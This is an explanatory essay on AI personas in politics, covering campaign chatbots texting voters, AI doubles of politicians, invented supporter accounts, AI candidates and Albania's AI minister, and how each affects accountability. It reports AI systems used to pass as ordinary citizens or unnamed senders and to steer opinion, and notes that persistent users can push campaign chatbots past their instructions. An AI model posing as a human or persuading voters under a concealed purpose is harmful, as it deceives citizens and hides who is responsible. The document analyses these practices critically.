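# AI personas in politics: voter trust, accountability and disclosure

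## What AI personas in politics are and who stands behind them

In politics, an AI persona is an AI system that a person or organisation presents to citizens as an individual, with a name, a voice, a face or a first-person role. Citizens can often talk with it. Some personas use the name of a real politician, some use an invented name, and others pose as members of the public. A persona's human principal is the person or organisation that deploys it and on whose behalf it speaks or decides. Principals include campaigns, outside groups and governments.

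In the days before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election of April 2026, voters got a text message about Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate. It invited questions about her record and said, "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions". According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received texts like this, and software answered the more than 10,000 who wrote back.

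The texts to those 10,000 people came from Defend Our Courts, a political action committee (a body that raises and spends money on elections), and not from Taylor. Her campaign told the station that it could not control what outside groups did. The committee had hired a texting company named Convos, which built its product around Taylor's voting history and policy positions, as Deseret News (2026) reported. The answers were about Taylor and aimed to help her win, but the human principal was a committee that few voters could have named. Taylor was therefore the obvious person to blame for any answer a voter disliked.

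### Four kinds of persona

Personas fall into four kinds, depending on who the citizen is supposed to be dealing with. All four can use the same technology.

| Kind | What the citizen meets | Human principal | Can the voter see the principal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual politician | An AI persona that is itself the candidate or office-holder | The person, party or government that enters it in a race or gives it a post | Usually, though not always who settles its answers and decisions |
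| AI double | An AI persona that speaks as a real, named politician | Most often the politician's campaign, but sometimes an ally, an opponent or a hoaxer | The politician is in full view and may not be the principal |
| AI campaign agent | An AI system that converses with voters for a campaign by phone, text or chat | The campaign, or an outside group that backs it | Only if the message names the principal |
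| Invented supporter | An AI persona that passes for an ordinary citizen or influencer | Whoever pays for it or runs it | No |

AI doubles of politicians are not always controlled by the politicians they imitate. *AI has entered the race to primary Joe Biden* (Moran, 2024) reports that in January 2024 there was briefly a bot version of Dean Phillips, the congressman running against Biden. Jason Palmer, another challenger, relied heavily on similar AI avatars and won the primary in American Samoa. *AI and the Future of American Politics* (Schneier on Security) describes Palmer's case alongside another from the same election cycle, in which Representative Don Beyer declined to take part in a debate and two of his challengers had an AI avatar represent him. In New Hampshire that year, residents got automated calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice, telling them to skip the Democratic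 primary. Beyer's absence gave the debate audience a clue about who was behind his avatar, but the people who answered the New Hampshire calls had no such clue.

The principal behind an AI campaign agent may be the candidate's own campaign or somebody else. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, described himself to CBS News as "personally pretty against AI" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026), but his team used chatbots to text voters. A voter who objected could complain to Parsi, whereas in Wisconsin the same kind of text led back to a committee. Some products also fit two categories. IONCandidate, a texting system described by CMOtech, works as a campaign agent but replies in the candidate's voice. That makes it an AI double by the test used here, because the citizen is supposed to be hearing from the candidate.

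When a persona is an invented supporter, voters can't see who is behind it. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) traced a network of at least 686 X accounts that used language models to write replies under real users' posts. The accounts posed as ordinary conservatives and intervened in Republican primaries and in general elections against Democrats.

A campaign to influence American opinion on Israel, rather than any one election, shows how many organisations can stand behind such a persona. On 7 January 2026 a mother in Alabama named Jessica got a text from "John with Friends for Peace", who said he was gathering views on Israel. When she hesitated, John offered a "listening ear". Over three days he argued that the alliance with Israel served both countries, and when she mentioned that she got her news from X, he warned her about fake accounts from Gaza and sent a video. Responsible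 Statecraft's *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts* found no organisation called Friends for Peace. The links in the messages led to Clock Tower X, the firm of Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, which had a contract with Israel's foreign ministry. Bedor, in *My First Encounter With a Political Spambot*, used public filings to trace a similar texter named "Emma" and found that the communications agency Havas stood between Parscale's firm and the Israeli state. Another company, Sparkfire, managed the messages.

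In January, Responsible Statecraft could not determine whether John was a machine. By July, a Wall Street Journal investigation, relayed by Ynetnews, had established that AI wrote the messages and that Israel's government paid for them. WBUR's *Israel is trying to sway American sentiments through AI-written text messages* (2026) gave the same account in August. Sparkfire maintains that human staff take part throughout and deal with recipients directly. Both accounts can be true, and recipients cannot tell which sentences came from AI and which from staff.

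### How a persona is built

The engine is a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to estimate which word, or piece of a word, comes next. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece; the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the reply is complete. If *c* stands for everything the model has in front of it when it starts, the probability of a reply made up of the pieces w₁, w₂, …, wₙ is

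P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

A campaign rarely touches the model. What it can shape is *c*.

Part of *c* is a set of written instructions that the voter does not see. They set the persona's name, tone and goal, list the subjects to avoid and specify when to pass a conversation to a member of staff. Another part comes from a store of the candidate's positions. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes how clients of Convos supply biographies, platforms, policies and event details. IONCandidate uses the official platform, the voting record and approved messaging. When a voter writes in, software can search the store for relevant passages and give them to the model along with the conversation so far. Vendors tend to say that they "train" an agent on such material. That can mean altering the model itself, but supplying relevant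 passages with each question is simpler and gives much the same result.

For phone calls, the builder adds speech recognition and a synthetic voice. A cloned voice is a synthetic voice fitted to recordings of one person. To add a face, the builder uses video software that moves the lips of a filmed or generated image in time with the words. Adding a voice or a face doesn't change how the system generates its replies.

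People still handle parts of these conversations. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, the Republican strategist Eric Wilson says that a person writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and that the AI takes over when the recipient replies. IONCandidate hands sensitive or complicated exchanges to staff. Between these points, nobody approves each sentence before it reaches the voter.

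Tom Carroll, who co-founded Convos, said his product differed from ChatGPT and Gemini because it relied only on data from Defend Our Courts. That restriction limits what the product can draw on but doesn't determine the wording of its answers. Carroll also promises an answer within 30 seconds, in any language, to whatever question a voter asks, and no campaign could write all of those answers beforehand. Fully scripted systems do exist. Megan Iorio, a lawyer who works on electronic privacy, thought some of the Friends for Peace texts followed a simple pattern in which the sender summarised the recipient's last message and then chose from a list of prepared remarks. That much control makes for a poor conversation. Beth Surdut, an artist who got one of the texts in June, noticed that the replies kept rephrasing her own statements.

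A campaign has only loose control over a model that composes freely. The voter chooses the subject, and if the store holds nothing relevant, the model relies on patterns from its general training, which the campaign did not write and cannot inspect. The instructions are only more text in *c*. They make some replies much likelier than others without ruling any out, and a persistent user can work against them. An early example is "Ashley", an AI phone volunteer for the Pennsylvania congressional candidate Shamaine Daniels in 2023. Swenson's *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* reports that when the Associated Press tested Ashley, it answered accurately on the candidate's positions but gave false information once the conversation moved away from politics. Models have improved a great deal since, so such errors are probably rarer, but the mechanism behind them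 remains. Nathan Rifkin, who runs a progressive texting firm, still considers it a reason not to use such chatbots. He told NPR that users can lead a chatbot into "some pretty horrific things", and that the harm is worse if it happens in the candidate's voice.

Like AI personas, human volunteers improvise, and candidates have always had to accept the consequences of what their canvassers said. Carroll calls his product "the greatest volunteer you've ever had". But a single set of instructions governs thousands of an AI persona's conversations at once, so a mistake in those instructions can affect far more voters than one careless canvasser could. Like the scripts and talking points that campaigns give volunteers, the instructions are a written record of what the persona was supposed to make people believe or do.

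### Accountability and manipulation

Accountability here means citizens' ability to learn who is responsible, demand an explanation from them and punish them. Citizens can have some of these abilities without the others. In Wisconsin, a reporter could identify Defend Our Courts, and its co-founder Joe Bachman explained his reasons on the record. But the committee was harder to punish, because people ordinarily punish politicians by voting against them, and the committee was not on the ballot. With Friends for Peace, even the attempt to get an explanation failed. When asked whether it was a real organisation, Parscale replied, "What do you define as a real organization?"

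Some of the uncertainty about who is behind a political message predates AI personas. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland, complained to NPR about campaign texts in general, saying she could not tell who sent them. She added that even with an AI that claimed to give her good information, she would have "no idea who's on the other side". It is unclear whether AI personas make this problem worse.

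Voinea and three co-authors (2026), writing about human-like digital agents that run partly or wholly without continuous human control, propose that someone should be responsible for political speech, that economic power should not dominate it, and that its origin should be verifiable. They have virtual-reality worlds in mind, but the requirements for responsibility and a traceable origin apply just as well to text messages. Those two requirements concern finding the principal and don't guarantee that citizens can do anything once they have found one.

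Manipulation is influence that depends on a concealed purpose, and it would fail if the listener learned what the speaker was trying to achieve. Panagopoulou (2025) writes in *Artificial intelligence and democracy* that voter manipulation is old, but that digital manipulation differs because it often happens without our knowledge. By this definition, manipulation does not require a lie. John could have manipulated Jessica while telling her only true things, if she kept talking only because she took him for someone collecting opinions. Parscale said one aim of the work was to find people's biggest concerns about Israel in order to fight them, and to report the responses to the Israeli government. Manipulation also does not require hiding that the speaker is a machine. The Wisconsin texts were labelled as coming from a virtual assistant. Defend Our Courts said their purpose was to help voters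 "make an informed decision", and it sent them to undecided voters in order to elect Taylor. The reporting cannot establish how many of those voters recognised the second purpose.

Do AI personas weaken citizens' ability to hold the people behind them to account, and which disclosures have any effect? An identity disclosure tells people that the speaker or the content is AI, as the Wisconsin text did. A sponsor disclosure names whoever paid for or deployed the message, as the small print on Parscale's websites names the State of Israel. An intent disclosure would tell people what the system has been instructed to make them believe or do, and how. Surdut wanted an identity disclosure because she did not want to converse with an AI, even for a cause she believed in. Nate, a Californian who had been texting with "Tom", wanted to know who was influencing him and why.

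### How to read the experiments

Few studies measure accountability itself. Most measure trust, attitudes or blame, and any conclusions about accountability are inferred from those. The better studies are randomised experiments, which assign people by chance to either a treatment, such as a conversation with a persuasive chatbot, or a comparison group. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in age, party and everything else, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the treatment caused the difference.

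For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers e-mailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand, enrolled. In each group, 81 per cent answered the final survey. The equal response rates matter because the groups would no longer have been comparable if the people whom the treatment annoyed had dropped out. Randomisation does not affect who signs up, though, and the participants were more Democratic and more politically engaged than registered voters at large.

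That was a field experiment, which follows people over time in something close to ordinary life. A survey experiment is cheaper and more artificial. In the survey experiment in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), participants in the United States and Britain read a short scenario and imagined that either a campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them to try to change their mind on an issue. The wording of the two versions is otherwise almost identical, so the design isolates the effect of the word "AI" well, but it only measures reactions to an imagined event.

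Studies of persuasion often record opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 might mean total opposition to a policy and 100 total support. An effect of three points means that the treated group's average differed from the comparison group's by three points. How large that is depends on how widely people's opinions vary to begin with. The standard deviation measures this spread. It is the square root of the average squared distance between each person's score and the group's average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a three-point effect is 3/25, or 0.12 standard deviations. Expressing effects this way lets readers compare studies that used different scales.

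A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and a standard deviation of 25. The standard error, which is the typical chance error in the difference between the two averages, is √(25²/1,000 + 25²/1,000), or about 1.1 points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so a measured effect of three points has an interval from 0.8 to 5.2. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. With only 100 people in each group, the same three-point effect would have an interval from roughly −4 to 10. That range includes zero, and the data are as consistent with no effect as with a large one.

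## How an AI persona could weaken democratic accountability

How elections hold politicians to account determines what a study of AI personas should measure. *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon, 1999) gives two conditions for one person to be accountable to another. The first person must have an understood obligation to act on the second's behalf, and the second must have some power to punish or reward the first for how they do it. Economists call the first person the agent and the second the principal, so in an election the politician is the agent and the voter is the principal. A politician who deploys an AI persona is the voters' agent and also the persona's principal, and voters can punish or reward only the politician.

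### Elections as sanction and as selection

On one view, elections act as a sanction, and politicians behave well because they expect voters to judge their record. *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation* (Przeworski, Stokes and Manin, 1999) gives an example. In good economic conditions, a government can choose a policy that gives citizens a welfare of 5 or a self-serving one that gives them 3. In bad conditions, citizens can get at most 3. Voters who know the conditions can demand 5 in good times and 3 in bad times, and a government that wants another term will deliver. Voters who don't know the conditions can't tell which to demand. If they demand 5 and times are bad, the government will lose whatever it does, so it serves its own interests. If they settle for 3 and times are good, it can serve its own interests and still win.

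The sanction therefore works only to the extent that voters are well informed. A government that wanted voters to settle for 3 would have to convince them that times were bad, and a chatbot could offer each voter the excuse they were most likely to accept. This extends the model to a technology it was not designed to cover.

Voters also use elections to try to choose people who would behave well even if nobody could remove them. As Przeworski and colleagues point out, voters have only one vote with which to choose good politicians and discipline incumbents. These purposes conflict because a decent incumbent gains less by being decent if voters will switch whenever a challenger looks better. Selection can still matter a great deal. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which some politicians always make an effort and others are opportunists.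 In the model, good long-run outcomes are possible even when the threat of replacement never fully disciplines the opportunists.

The voters in that model observe how incumbents perform. Someone who has only chatted with a candidate's AI double has instead observed how well an AI system follows the campaign's instructions, so the double's patient replies are poor evidence that the candidate is patient.

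Campaign promises depend on both mechanisms. No democracy legally compels politicians to carry out their platforms, according to Przeworski and colleagues, and courts in several countries, including Poland, have rejected citizens' suits over broken promises. Politicians can have good reason to depart from their platforms, since conditions change and they learn from one another and from experts. They are restrained partly by the wish to be believed next time. That restraint depends on voters connecting the promise with the politician, and an AI persona could weaken that connection.

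### The steps of holding someone to account

Citizens also demand answers between elections. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum it must answer to, such as a parliament, a court, a journalist or the electorate. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only supplying information. Transparency alone is also not enough, because an organisation can publish everything without anyone in particular examining it.

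Bovens was writing about European institutions, which act under their own names. When the speaker may be hidden, some work has to happen before anyone can ask for an explanation. Olsen's description, quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, begins with establishing facts and assigning responsibility. Together, these accounts give four steps: somebody notices the act, traces it to a principal, gets an explanation and imposes a penalty. Voters can punish a principal without getting an explanation, but they have to find the principal first.

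An AI campaign agent could weaken accountability mostly at the first step, finding out what was said, because it holds thousands of private conversations that no journalist or opponent hears. If an outside group runs the agent, it is also harder to trace who is responsible. With an AI double of a politician, the main problem is tracing responsibility, because voters are likely to blame the politician, who may not be responsible. The politician can also disown the double's words, or dismiss a true recording as fake (the liar's dividend).

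A virtual politician is easy to recognise as an AI, but it can weaken accountability once it holds a post. If a government appoints an AI system, as Albania did with Diella, the system can generate reasons for a decision on request, but these may not be the reasons that motivated the people actually in charge. The system also loses nothing if it is removed from the post.

When an AI persona poses as an ordinary supporter, readers don't realise that anyone is campaigning, let alone who is behind it. Such personas may also mislead citizens about what other citizens think. The Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* warns that coordinated AI personalities can create an illusion of widespread agreement, which can then shift real opinions. If voters judge how serious a scandal is by other people's complaints, a large number of fake, satisfied citizens could make it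 look trivial.

Even a known organisation can be hard to hold to account. Bovens describes "the problem of many hands", in which outsiders cannot work out who inside an organisation contributed what to a decision. The chain of firms behind the Friends for Peace texts is an example. Using a language model adds its developer to such a chain.

### What a false promise costs

A simple calculation shows why the early steps matter. Suppose that a candidate is considering a false promise and cares only about votes. The expected cost is

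chance of detection × chance that voters pin it on the candidate × votes lost if they do.

All the numbers below are invented. The promise wins 2,000 votes, and a candidate who is caught and blamed loses 5,000.

| How the candidate makes the promise | Detection | Attribution | Expected cost in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a public speech | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3,600 |
| Through a persona that tells each voter something different | 0.2 | 0.9 | 900 |
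| Through a persona that tells everyone the same thing, which the campaign then calls a malfunction | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1,200 |
| Through a persona, with tailoring and the malfunction excuse | 0.2 | 0.3 | 300 |

When the candidate lies in a speech, she can expect to lose more support than she gains. In each of the other cases she can expect to gain more than she loses, even though voters are just as angry when they catch the lie and blame her. With these figures, she benefits from lying whenever the probability of detection multiplied by the probability that voters attribute a detected lie to her is below 2,000/5,000, or 0.4.

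Tailoring false promises to small groups of voters makes each promise less likely to be exposed, but it does not reduce the chance that at least one will be. Suppose that 10,000 voters hear a false promise, and each has a one-in-5,000 chance of checking it and going public. If they all hear the same promise, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. If the persona instead makes 100 different false promises to groups of 100 voters, each promise has only a 2 per cent chance of exposure, but the chance that at least one is exposed is still 86 per cent. Tailoring therefore protects the campaign only if the discovery of one false promise does not lead people to the others. A reporter who obtained the persona's instructions or conversation logs would find them all at once.

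### The arguments that personas do harm

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) offers a serious philosophical version of the malfunction excuse. It starts from the principle that people deserve blame only for what they can control. A machine's operator is responsible while the machine behaves as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Someone who burns a house down by using a candle normally is at fault, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. This division of responsibility fails for machines that learn. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from the terrain it crosses and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command this, and the programmer could not have known what the vehicle would learn. Matthias uses "responsibility gap" for such cases, in which nobody has enough control to deserve the blame.

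A campaign would have a weaker case for using the same defence about a promise that its chatbot improvised. Matthias's machines change their own rules while they operate, whereas a campaign usually works with a model that stays fixed during a conversation and instructions that the campaign can rewrite. Although the campaign can't predict each reply, it can expect some to be wrong, test for them and decide whether to use the system at all. Matthias similarly concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a self-adjusting lift without proper warning of its dangers.

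Voters, moreover, can throw out a government without proof of control. They can do so on any grounds, and Przeworski and colleagues mention failure to qualify for the World Cup. The gap therefore weakens elections only if voters accept it as an excuse. Courts are more constrained, because American free-speech law sometimes requires proof of a speaker's culpable state of mind. Legal Theory Blog's *Norton on Nonhuman Speakers and the Constitution* (2026) presents an essay by the law professor Helen Norton on what happens to such doctrines when nobody can identify a human speaker.

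Companies have already tried to shift responsibility for what their chatbots say. Stanger and Schneier (2026) recall in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* that Air Canada argued before a tribunal in 2024 that its customer-service chatbot was legally separate from the airline and responsible for its own conduct. After the chatbot Grok praised Hitler, its maker xAI attributed the posts to a code update independent of the model, and an apology appeared under Grok's own name. Stanger and Schneier say the industry wants "agency without accountability".

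Deb Roy, who studies communication at MIT, argues in a passage quoted by MIT News that social, legal and reputational penalties presuppose a continuous agent "whose future can be made worse by what they say". A language model is not such an agent. In *Words Without Consequence*, Roy (2026) fears that people will come to accept "words without ownership". Przeworski and colleagues make a related argument about term limits, that a politician who can't run again has no electoral reason to behave well. A persona is always in that position, and a campaign can replace an unpopular one with another under a new name.

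Voters might grow fond of an AI persona even though it has nothing to lose. If it apologises, they may direct some of their anger at it instead of at the campaign. They might equally resent a politician who has a machine apologise, and we can't tell from theory which reaction is more likely.

Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's broader case against AI systems that pass for human, which he called "counterfeit people." He wanted the law to ban making them or passing them on. He argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. Counterfeit people, he thought, would let the powerful capture citizens' attention and talk them into policies that leave them open to further manipulation, or else citizens would stop paying attention altogether. He proposed watermarks that devices would detect, "horrific penalties" for disabling them, and liability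 for makers.

Some readers objected that Dennett's own philosophy undercut his argument, because he held that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer helps to predict it. Others answered that being a person takes more than having beliefs in this sense, and that a ban on machines posing as people doesn't depend on whether machines have beliefs. Because his argument is about such posing, it applies directly to invented supporters but has much less force against the Wisconsin texts, which came from a self-described virtual assistant.

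Voinea and her co-authors call their three criteria for political speech the Principle of Accountable Free Expression. The criteria are authenticity (someone is responsible), non-domination (money does not dominate) and verifiability (people can check the origin), and none of them depends on whether the speaker is human. They worry that human-like agents could simulate political participation and fabricate majorities, distorting the signals that give democratic decisions their legitimacy.

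A machine-written text could satisfy the first criterion if someone takes responsibility for it. Friends for Peace plainly failed the third while recipients had no way to find the sponsor. The second is harder to apply, because rich campaigns have always bought more advertising than poor ones, and anyone using it would have to decide how much paid conversation amounts to domination. The principle separates better personas from worse ones but does not show how much damage the worse ones do.

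### Could an AI system be a representative?

The case for AI representatives starts from the shortcomings of human ones. In Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026), the philosopher Ted Lechterman grants that chatbots need no rest, can deal with everyone at once and are not easily tempted by money or glory. The physicist César Hidalgo makes a more radical proposal, to give each citizen a software agent that has information about their preferences and negotiates with other citizens' agents.

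*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests part of that idea. Parties offer their policies in bundles, so a voter who likes half of each platform has no good option. During Brazil's 2022 election, volunteers chose between randomly paired proposals from a list of 67, drawn from the programmes of the two main presidential candidates. The researchers trained six language models on such data and used them to predict choices the models had not seen. These predictions were usually more accurate than assuming that people always side with the candidate who shares their political orientation. This supports the claim that software can capture preferences that party labels miss. The study did not test whether citizens could challenge or dismiss an agent that misjudged their preferences.

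A virtual politician that did as citizens told it would amount to the binding mandate that no democracy has adopted. AI Steve, a persona that stood for the British parliament, came close. Constituents would vote on proposals, and its creator, Steve Endacott, would carry out whatever won more than half. The old objections to binding mandates, that a majority can be mistaken and that conditions can change after it has voted, also apply here. According to an analysis in The Conversation, the persona could also let Endacott stay away from the constituency. The analysis raised the question of whether the creators, Endacott or the voters who shaped the persona's positions would answer for its errors.

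Lechterman objects that elected office requires someone who can supervise staff, negotiate with colleagues and take responsibility. He also doubts that Hidalgo's scheme would abolish intermediaries, since the experts who design the algorithms would become kingmakers and would need some form of election to authorise them. The accountability problem would then shift to these experts, who are even less visible to voters.

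### The replies

Politicians have used surrogates and ghostwriters for as long as there have been campaigns, and voters have coped. Sarah Fisher and her colleagues similarly argue that AI-generated content on social media poses the same kind of threat as ordinary harmful content, only in far greater volume, and that platforms should enforce their existing rules. Stanger and Schneier see a difference in kind. No one at the company behind a chatbot writes, reads or chooses its words before they reach the user. A candidate who delivers a ghostwritten speech has at least adopted the words as her own by reading them aloud.

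The comparison to ghostwriters works when a human reviews an AI persona's words, but it weakens as review decreases. Without review, canvassers are a closer comparison, because nobody approves their sentences either. But a campaign that wanted 500 canvassers to mislead people would need all 500 to keep quiet, and any of them could refuse or talk to a reporter. A handful of staff can write a persona's instructions.

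Defenders of AI personas can argue that they leave better records than canvassers do. A doorstep conversation usually survives only in two people's memories, while a text exchange stays on the voter's phone and probably on the vendor's servers. In the invented example above, logs that raised detection to 0.9 and attribution to 0.95 would bring the expected loss from the lie to 4,275 votes, more than the loss from lying in a speech. But the campaign has all the conversations, while each voter has only their own. Even if the campaign released them, Bovens's point about transparency would still apply, because somebody would have to read them and demand answers.

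A persona can also answer far more voters than a candidate can meet. Harvard's Ash Center likened campaign chatbots to a town hall in every living room at once. Voters who would otherwise get no reply gain information, but the persona's answers contribute less to accountability, which in Bovens's sense requires the actor to justify its own conduct and face judgement. At a real town hall, people hear each other's questions, and the candidate may have to change her mind in front of them. A campaign could restore some of this accountability by having the candidate read and respond to the complaints its persona collects.

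The law can close much of the attribution gap by declaring who is responsible. In 2026 a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google, whose AI-written search summaries had falsely tied two publishers to scams. Techdirt reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content. Google had argued that nobody should trust such a summary without checking it. Stanger and Schneier would make builders and deployers liable for an automated system's output unless a human adopts it as their own. Roy goes further in *Q&A* (Dizikes, 2026), arguing that someone should be answerable for every text in public life.

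Applied to campaigns, such a rule would work like what Bovens calls corporate accountability, in which the forum holds the organisation responsible without first establishing which employee did what. A campaign could no longer escape responsibility for defamation or fraud by blaming a malfunction. The rule would do little about broken promises, because courts have declined to hear citizens' claims over them even when the politician made the promise in person. It would help least against invented supporters, because it requires an identifiable defendant.

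Some speakers ought to be beyond punishment. In *Synthetic dissidents*, Malý and Staunæs defend AI avatars as survival tools for people whom a repressive state would punish for speaking. Their argument does not extend to candidates and governments, because citizens demand accountability from people who have power or want it, not from people hiding from it.

### Which premises evidence could test

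Experiments cannot settle whether it is fair to blame a campaign when its AI persona says something the campaign could not foresee, or whether an office-holder must be a person, but most of the other premises are empirical.

Researchers should use an audit to test the claim that private conversations make false or contradictory answers harder to detect. They could pose as different kinds of voter, ask a campaign's persona and its human canvassers the same questions, and count the contradictions. They would also need to learn how often real voters notice and report a false answer, since contradictions that everyone spots would do a campaign little good.

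A randomised experiment could test the malfunction excuse. Participants would read about the same false promise from a candidate, a staff member or an AI persona, with or without a claim that the system had failed. They would then say whom they blame and how they would vote. Varying the persona's name, face and apology would test whether sympathy for it protects the candidate. If blame moved to the persona but support for the candidate fell just as much, the argument about sympathy would be much weaker.

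To test the benefit of wider access, researchers could offer a persona to some voters, a leaflet to others and nothing to a third group, and later ask all of them what the candidate stands for. They could also ask the first two groups who sent the material. The value of logs depends on institutions, so researchers could check whether anyone outside the campaign obtains them and whether a politician has ever faced consequences for their contents. Votes lost to scandal are the hardest to measure, because researchers cannot assign real scandals at random and cannot observe the scandals that undetected campaigns would have faced if caught.

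## AI systems that ran for office or were given one

Since 2017, people in several countries have presented AI systems as candidates for public office, and the governments of Romania and Albania have given AI systems official titles. None of the candidacies in the table succeeded, and every one that reached a ballot had a human as the legal candidate.

| AI system | Office sought | Who would have held it | Votes |
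|---|---|---|---|
| Alisa | President of Russia, 2018 | Nobody, as there was no known candidacy | None |
| SAM | None in particular, New Zealand | Nobody, as there was no candidacy | None |
| The "AI mayor" | Mayor of Tama, Japan, 2018 and 2022 | Michihito Matsuda | About 4,000 in 2018, fewer in 2022 |
| Leader Lars | Seats in the Danish parliament, 2022 | Human members of the Synthetic Party | None, as the party missed the ballot |
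| AI Steve | Member of Parliament for Brighton Pavilion, 2024 | Steve Endacott | 179 |
| VIC | Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 | Victor Miller | 327 of about 11,500 |

Gaitana, an AI persona linked to a candidacy in Colombia's 2026 elections, is not in the table because its place on the ballot and its result are unconfirmed.

### Campaigns that never reached the ballot

In 2017, the Russian YouTuber Evgeny Rodionov organised a petition to enter Alisa, a virtual assistant made by the technology company Yandex, in the 2018 presidential election. His website announced that AI was running for president, but Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, found no indication that he tried to submit the candidacy. A team of researchers in New Zealand introduced a chatbot called SAM as "a representative for the future". They promised "true representation" of people's wishes and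 left open the possibility that SAM would eventually stand as a candidate. When New Zealand held its next general election in 2020, the project had not posted on social media for two years.

The artists' collective Computer Lars and the MindFuture foundation founded Denmark's Synthetic Party in 2022. Its figurehead was Leader Lars, a chatbot that people could talk to on Discord. The founders had trained it on the programmes of Danish fringe parties, and they said the party would represent citizens who don't vote. The party tried to enter that year's general election but fell far short of the about 20,000 signatures it needed. Its claim to represent non-voters would have been hard to test even if it had got on the ballot, because people who stay at home have given up the chance to vote against a party that misrepresents them.

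### Candidates who promised to follow a machine

Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, with a robot on his posters and a promise to let AI guide the city's policies. His support fell when he ran again four years later. Matsuda proposed using AI to make decisions, whereas Takahiro Anno, who ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, used an avatar of himself to answer voters' questions.

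Victor Miller promised to give up the most control, saying that if he became mayor of Cheyenne, a chatbot named VIC would make the decisions and he would carry them out. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a person could hold the office, and Miller was the legal candidate. The result Kayser-Bril gives for him comes to 2.8 per cent of the vote. Kayser-Bril also says Miller's claim to be the first person to put AI directly on the ballot is false.

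Miller had built VIC on technology from OpenAI, which cut off his access during the campaign for breaking its rules on political use. If he had been in office, the California company could have removed the city's chief decision-maker overnight, and Cheyenne's voters could not have voted the company out.

AI Steve had a more elaborate procedure. Its creator, Steve Endacott, ran Neural Voice, the technology company behind the campaign. The Conversation notes that he had already stood for office as an ordinary human candidate, losing as a Conservative in Rochdale's local elections in 2022. The plan for Brighton had four steps:

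1. Constituents talk with AI Steve at any hour and raise problems or propose policies.
2. The software turns what they have told it into draft positions.
3. A panel of local people, whom the campaign called validators, votes on the drafts. A draft with more than 50 per cent support becomes policy.
4. Endacott sits in the House of Commons and votes as the panel has decided.

Much of the power lies in the second step, drafting the proposals. A hundred complaints about parking could become a proposal for more spaces or for fewer cars, and the panel would vote only on the version it received. Endacott's own company supplied the software that would write the drafts.

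The panel's size also matters because the 50 per cent threshold counts only those who take part. If 400 people voted on a draft, 201 of them could decide how the member for a constituency of more than 70,000 electors would vote. As The Conversation points out, a simple majority can also commit the member to something that nearly half of the participants oppose.

Endacott alone would have been legally responsible. British members of Parliament may vote as they please, so nobody could have forced him to obey the panel. If he had disobeyed it, constituents could not have removed him until the next election, because they can petition to recall a member only after certain criminal convictions or a suspension from the House.

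Political responsibility would have been harder to assign. A member who casts an unpopular vote normally has to defend it. Endacott could have replied that he was only following instructions, and the panel members who gave them would not have been on the ballot. The Conversation adds that how AI Steve processed proposals might have been unclear to ordinary voters. Endacott could have reduced that problem by publishing the original conversations, the drafts and the panel's votes. Voters would then have known more about how he reached decisions than they know about how most politicians do, but he would still have been the only person they could punish at an election.

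Andrew Gray, a lawyer, had made a similar offer in northern England a year earlier. He promised to use Polis, a program for collecting opinions, to become a "superhuman Member of Parliament". He won 99 of about 36,000 votes.

### From chatbot to minister in Albania

Governments can give an AI system a title without asking voters. In March 2023 Romania introduced Ion, presented as the world's first AI councillor, to analyse and summarise what citizens wanted. The prime minister demonstrated it in a live dialogue that, according to Kayser-Bril, later turned out to be staged. Ion's website stopped responding in early 2025.

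Albania's Diella, whose name means "sun", has lasted longer and has a grander title. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault (2025) traces it to January 2025, when it appeared as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Citizens could use voice commands to get electronically stamped state documents. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI in Albanian) built the chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. AKSHI runs the state's digital systems and, according to the Swiss journalist Anliker, reports directly to the prime minister, Edi Rama.

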